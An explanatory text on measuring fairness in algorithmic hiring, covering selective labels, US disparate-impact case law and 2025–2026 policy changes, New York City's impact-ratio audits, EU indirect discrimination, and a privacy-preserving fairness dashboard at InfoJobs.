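
Job performance has the further drawback that an employer never observes it for the people it rejects. Computer scientists call such records selective labels. An employer might try to work around the gap by calculating the TPR from its staff records, but everyone in those records has ŷ = 1. The calculation is therefore

Pr(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, hired) = 1,

or 100 per cent for every group. A firm that hired all of 100 qualified men and only one of 100 qualified women would get 100 per cent for both. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, include this result in a proof that equality among accepted people does not guarantee equality among all applicants.

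The usual remedy is to have a model fill in the missing records, but this reintroduces the original problem. With 60 misrecorded women in the pool, the system has rejected 276 women, of whom 78 are qualified. If the model estimates that only 24 are qualified, the women's TPR appears to be 102 out of 126, or 81 per cent, when it is really 57 per cent. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this distortion grows with the share of a group that the employer rejects and with the model's average error on those people, which the employer cannot observe.

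Selective labels also make some errors last longer than others. An employer that hires an unqualified man will discover the mistake, but as Liao and Naghizadeh point out, an employer that rejects a qualified woman never sees the work that would correct her record.

Li and colleagues faced this problem at a Fortune 500 company hiring for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared its recruiters with two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other ranked applicants by an optimistic estimate of that chance, which favoured those whose chances were more uncertain, so that it would learn about kinds of applicant the company had seldom interviewed.

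| Who chooses | Selected applicants eventually hired | Black or Hispanic share of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Best prediction | 32% | 4.2% |
| Prediction with credit for uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% |

The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because many of the applicants they selected were never interviewed. The researchers inferred whether these applicants would have been hired from the outcomes of interviewed applicants with similar CVs, which is reasonable if screeners saw little that the CV data left out. To check this, they compared strict and lenient screeners, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. Applicants whom strict screeners passed were no more likely to be hired later than those whom lenient screeners passed, so the screeners did not seem to be acting on useful information missing from the data.

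The two algorithms were similarly successful at finding people the company would hire, but they chose very different groups. So a shortage of successful Black and Hispanic applicants in the records was poor evidence about the applicants the company had not tried. The results were similar when the researchers counted job offers instead of completed hires.

Hiring decisions are still the company's own judgement, and biased interviewers would distort them. The researchers also had performance ratings and promotion records for a small number of employees. The algorithms' scores seemed to match these records better than a model of the recruiters' choices did. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers only people the company hired and relies partly on managers' opinions.

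### What equal selection rates assume

Defenders of conditional measures can reply that ignoring the records also requires assumptions. Anyone can calculate a DI of 0.69 without knowing who is qualified, but calling it unfair requires a view about the applicants' qualifications. Friedler and colleagues accept that if the groups really differ in ability, equal selection rates discriminate against the stronger group.

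Supporters of equal rates can still reply, as described earlier, that the records are wrong or that the differences are unjust, and better records could refute only the first reply.

### Evidence that could decide a case

The most direct way to test the records is to give some rejected candidates a trial. With 60 misrecorded women, the system has rejected 252 women recorded as unqualified, and 54 of them can do the job. If the employer tried out 50 of the 252, chosen at random, it would expect to find about 11 capable women, whereas it would find none if the records were right. The employer should also try out rejected men, because finding just as many capable men would suggest that the records were unreliable for everyone. The people who judge the trial should not know who was originally rejected, or the same bias could affect their judgments.

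Few employers will hire 50 people they expect to fail, and such a trial would be dangerous for surgeons or pilots. Randomly assigning candidates to strict and lenient screeners costs less, and a company may already have records of such assignments. This method shows how candidates near the cut-off perform, but it reveals little about those every screener would reject.

A company can also audit its ratings when the work leaves something to examine, such as code, reports or recorded sales calls. It could remove the names and ask new assessors to rate the work. If women's ratings rose relative to men's, this would be evidence of bias in the original ratings and would give a rough idea of its size. If they did not, the original raters would look more trustworthy, although old and new assessors could share the same mistaken idea of good work. Comparing the ratings with a second target, such as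 sales adjusted for territory, would help detect that mistake.

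## What discrimination law compares

Courts must decide discrimination cases without perfect records of who was qualified, and the law deals with this partly by setting out who has to prove what. In many cases, the rejected applicant first shows a difference in outcomes, and the employer must then justify the practice that caused it. One lawsuit can therefore involve an unconditional measure, a conditional one and a test of accuracy, each at a different step.

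### Treatment and impact

The main American statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of one of these characteristics, for instance by marking down CVs with women's names. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without a good enough business reason. A paired audit that changes only the name on a CV tests for the first kind, and a low disparate impact ratio (DI) is evidence of the second.

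The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black people disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without such intent. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

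The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues for narrowing disparate-impact claims, sets out the three steps of such a claim. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent among fairness measures.

| What has to be shown | By whom | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparate impact | Applicant | DI, with a significance test |
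| The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Employer | Accuracy of the predictions |
| The employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact | Applicant | Two systems compared on both accuracy and DI |

With a conditional measure, the auditor chooses which variables may excuse a gap between groups. Under Title VII, the employer must defend the variable it used, and showing that the variable correlates with the gap is not enough.

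The third step suits software because a developer can build many versions of a model and compare them. In the video-interview experiment by Booth and colleagues, leaving out voice and face data lowered accuracy only from 0.46 to 0.45 and raised average DI from 0.76 to 0.87. A rejected applicant could point to the word-only model as the alternative, and the case might then depend on whether that model is "equally effective".

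The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, give details for the first two steps. The agencies use the four-fifths calculation as a rough test for adverse impact. A procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, so an employer with a ratio below 0.80 needs to justify the procedure but has not necessarily discriminated.

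The guidelines accept three kinds of validation. Criterion-related validity requires data showing that scores predict important parts of job performance. Content validity means that the test samples the work itself, as a coding exercise does for a programmer. Construct validity means that the test measures a trait that matters for the job. A vendor of CV-ranking software would probably rely on the first kind, which requires the recorded qualification y. If supervisors underrate women, their ratings could help validate a model that also underrates them.

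### The qualified labour market

Applicants who sue an employer do not always have its selection rates. They may know only who works there, and must then argue about what the workforce should look like. *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a disparate-treatment case about a district near St. Louis, shows how much that argument depends on the reference population.

In Hazelwood School District v. United States, the trial court compared the district's share of black teachers with its share of black pupils, both of which were small, and found no discrimination. The Supreme Court held that the right comparison was with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market. Over two years the district had hired 405 teachers, 15 of them black. If the market included the city of St. Louis, 15.4 per cent of qualified teachers were black and the expected number of black hires was 62. Without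 the city, the share was 5.7 per cent and the expected number was 23.

The shortfall is about 6.5 standard deviations if the market includes the city and 1.7 if it doesn't. The Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three would make chance an unlikely explanation, so the choice of market could decide the case. The district wanted to leave the city out because the city's schools were trying to keep their own staff half black, which affected how many black teachers were available elsewhere. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider this. In CV ranking terms, the parties disagreed about the target share in skew@k.

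In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), most of the unskilled workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were nonwhite, while most of the workers in its other, generally better-paid jobs were white. The Supreme Court did not accept this difference as proof of discrimination, because the cannery workers were not necessarily qualified for the other jobs. The comparison should again have been with people who were qualified. The Court also required claimants to identify the specific practice that caused a gap.

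Congress reversed another part of *Wards Cove* in 1991 by making employers prove that a practice is justified, but it kept the requirement to identify a practice. However, if the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice, which could matter for a model that combines thousands of features.

Comparing a workforce with the qualified labour market is a loose form of conditioning on x. "Qualified" may mean little more than holding a teaching certificate, which does not measure how well someone teaches. The comparison also misses people whom the employer's rules have deterred. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama required its prison guards to meet minimum heights and weights, which would have excluded about 41 per cent of American women and under 1 per cent of men. The Supreme Court accepted those national figures instead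 of data on applicants because women who knew they were too small might not have applied.

An employer also cannot make up for an unfair selection stage at a later one. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 per cent of black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23 per cent of all black candidates and 14 per cent of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the final result was no defence, because candidates who had failed the test still had a claim. An auditor who multiplied the ratios for successive stages would have seen no overall disadvantage.

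### Do the rules lead to quotas?

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to discriminate, because almost every qualification affects some group more than another and an employer can avoid lawsuits most easily by balancing its hiring numbers across groups. The documentation rules add to the pressure. According to the opinion, the guidelines list 34 essential items for a study of criterion-related validity, 25 for construct validity and 19 for content validity. In the example pool, the employer could pay for such a study or select 20 more women to bring the ratio of selection rates to 0.80.

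The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven had done better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis in evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

Defenders reply that a statistical gap does not make an employer liable. In *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* (2026), the National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, stresses that an employer wins if the practice predicts who will do the job well, unless there is a fairer way to meet the same need. It gives the example that dropping an irrelevant credit check helps everyone the check excluded, including white men with a late student-loan payment, and doesn't require anyone to count people by group.

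Employers can respond to the law in either of the ways the two sides describe, and how hard it is to justify a practice affects which one they choose. If validation is slow and unpredictable, employers are tempted to balance the numbers instead. If almost any reason is accepted, they no longer have that temptation, but applicants lose most of the law's protection. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that aptitude tests and high-school requirements are job-related, although *Griggs* struck down requirements of this kind. The Office reconciles the two by pointing to signs of discriminatory intent in *Griggs*, where the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. However, the Court reasoned that a lack of discriminatory intent did not excuse the requirements.

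Under the opinion, even a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Software vendors that remove proxies because a model failed the four-fifths test may therefore be violating discrimination law while trying to comply with it. A defender of this practice would answer that the finished model applies the same rule to everyone, unlike a system with a separate cut-off for each group.

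### Federal policy since 2025

Executive Order 14281, signed by President Trump on April 23, 2025, aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), it directs agencies to give such cases low priority and to reassess pending investigations and lawsuits. According to the National Association of Realtors, it also directs the attorney general to consider whether federal authority overrides state laws.

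The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on June 9, 2026, at the request of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. It concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional and that disparate impact should serve only to uncover likely intentional discrimination. It would change all three steps:

- Applicants would need stronger proof that the practice itself caused the gap.
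- Employers would only have to show that the practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose.
- An alternative would have to work just as well at no greater cost, and a reasonable doubt about this would favour the employer.

Under the last of these, the word-only interview model would probably fail as an alternative because its accuracy is 0.01 lower, unless its lower cost counted in its favour.

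According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the opinion binds only the EEOC. It is not a court ruling or a statute, and Title VII still allows private disparate-impact claims, so an employer that relies on the opinion could lose in court. But employers who keep testing their tools also face a risk. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, welcomed the opinion and expects the EEOC to sue firms that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate-impact claims. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the memo makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

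The EEOC also plans to withdraw the guidelines, and Law360 reported that the proposal was under White House review. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists the agency's target dates as November 2026 for a final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect, but notes that such dates often slip. Withdrawal would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule, but not the liability that the rule helps to assess. Employers would lose an accepted method for showing that a test is valid, though courts might keep using the same principles. The EEOC says its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

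In July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending the reports in which larger private employers break down their staff by sex, race and job category (EEOC, 2026). Without these reports, outsiders would find it harder to make comparisons like the one in *Hazelwood*.

Some states are moving the other way. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. The law therefore combines an outcome rule with a process rule. Californian regulations from October 2025 make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims.

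The best-known lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, rests partly on a separate federal statute on age discrimination. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and every employer rejected him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to sue Workday as an agent of those employers. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, because they share the question of whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on them. This preliminary ruling was not a finding of discrimination, which Workday denies. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly excludes age discrimination, because age classifications receive less constitutional scrutiny than racial ones.

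### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 is unusual because it specifies a fairness measure. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools in the city have had to get the tools checked by an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate among the groups. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women.

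For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a gap among the top scorers. In a sample of 500 men and 500 women, half of each group might score above the median while the top tenth contains 75 men and 25 women. The impact ratio would be 1, but an employer that interviewed only the top tenth would select women at a third of the men's rate.

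The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.69 has complied, though a rejected applicant might use it in a lawsuit. Several employers may also share one audit of pooled data. The study of pymetrics by Bommasani and colleagues showed that pooling can hide large gaps in particular jobs.

Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The count cannot show how many broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies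 and found at least 17 possible violations.

### Justification in European law

In European Union law, the counterpart of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification, which requires a legitimate aim and an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must disprove it, which is how the Dutch complaint about Meta's job ads succeeded.

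European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths threshold, as He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) explain in *Co-designing for Compliance*. Judges look at the circumstances of each case, so a court may object to a system that passes a fairness measure or accept one that fails.

In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), for example, the European Court of Justice considered a British rule that required two years' service before a worker could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met this condition. The court doubted that the difference was large enough to suggest sex discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.89, which looks like a modest difference. But women were over a third more likely than men to fail the condition and go without protection, since the ratio of their failure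 rates is 1.38.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that judgements of this kind cannot be turned into a formula. They propose that courts always receive the same basic statistic, conditional demographic disparity, and decide what it means. Demographic disparity here is a group's share of the rejected candidates minus its share of the accepted ones. The conditional version makes this comparison among candidates who share a legitimate characteristic. The survey by Fabris and colleagues uses "demographic disparity" for the selection-rate difference.

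In the earlier example with two jobs, women were 46 per cent of all rejected applicants and 27 per cent of those selected, a disparity of 19 percentage points. Within each job the two shares were equal, so the conditional disparity was zero. A judge who saw both figures would know that the gap came from the jobs people applied for, and could ask why women applied more often than men for the job that was harder to get.

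A standard statistic would make cases easier to compare, and it can be calculated without a record of who was qualified. But somebody still has to choose the characteristic to condition on, and that choice can undermine the way the law divides the burden of proof. The employer should have to show that the choice of job justifies the gap. If the claimant's first statistic already conditions on the job, the gap disappears and the employer may never have to justify anything. Reporting the unconditional figure as well avoids this.

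Averaging over the jobs can mislead here too. In the earlier variant where women were behind in job 1 and ahead in job 2, their disparity is 6 points in job 1 and −18 in job 2. The average of about −6 makes women look favoured and hides their disadvantage in job 1, so a court should see the figure for each job.

### Fairness monitoring at InfoJobs

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes hiring systems as high-risk and requires their providers to look for discriminatory bias during development and to monitor the systems in use. It doesn't specify a fairness measure or a threshold. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for hiring systems until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

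He and colleagues worked out what such monitoring could look like with InfoJobs, a Spanish job platform. Their first obstacle was data protection law, which generally forbids companies from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation without valid consent. Applicants may not feel free to refuse a prospective employer, so their consent may not be valid. The AI Act's exception for checking bias covers the data used to develop a system, but not the monitoring of its later decisions.

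Their solution is for an independent body to ask candidates which group they belong to after they have heard the result, and then split each answer into two numbers. If a candidate's group has the code 2, the software might pick 7 at random, send 9 to the platform and keep −7. Neither number reveals the group by itself, but a joint calculation can add them up across many candidates and release only the totals. Candidates who decline get a dummy code, so the platform cannot tell who took part.

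Asking candidates for their data after they know the result reduces the pressure on them but may distort the sample. If 20 of 100 women are selected, and every rejected woman but only half of the selected ones give their data, the women's selection rate appears to be 11 per cent instead of 20. He and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know how results affect people's willingness to share their data.

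The team chose measures for several stages. Pool diversity is a group's share of the applicants. Group exposure is the group's share of recruiters' likely attention, which is weighted towards higher ranks. In a list of two men followed by two women, the weights used earlier for the discounted representation difference (DRD) would give women 36 per cent of the exposure. The dashboard also shows selection rates and equal opportunity, and can combine age with gender.

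In a demonstration, InfoJobs acted as the independent body and ran the calculations on about 1.8 million applications to 8,429 vacancies from the first half of 2024. The run took 46 minutes. It used only age and gender, which candidates had already chosen to provide and which the law protects less strictly than ethnicity or health. The test therefore shows that the method works at scale, but not whether candidates would trust an outside body with the more sensitive information.

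Equal opportunity was the hardest measure to set up, because nobody could label by hand who was qualified for each of thousands of vacancies. The researchers thought they had to use algorithmic matching scores as an approximation, and they warn that this can build bias into the definition. Suppose 100 men and 100 women can all do a job, but the score identifies 80 of the men and only 50 of the women as qualified. If recruiters contact half of each identified group, the dashboard shows equal opportunity, with a rate of 50 per cent for both. But recruiters have contacted 40 per cent of the capable men and only 25 per cent of the capable women. The researchers suggest having people and software label candidates together, though this would cost more and could still repeat recruiters' biases.

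Users also struggled to interpret the results. In one illustration, women make up 39 per cent of a vacancy's applicants. Whether that share looks low depends on the comparison, because the platform's average is 43 per cent but the figure for similar job titles is 35 per cent. The team could not settle on legally appropriate thresholds, which limited the dashboard's use for automatic alerts. The team treats thresholds as a way to flag risks for people to investigate.
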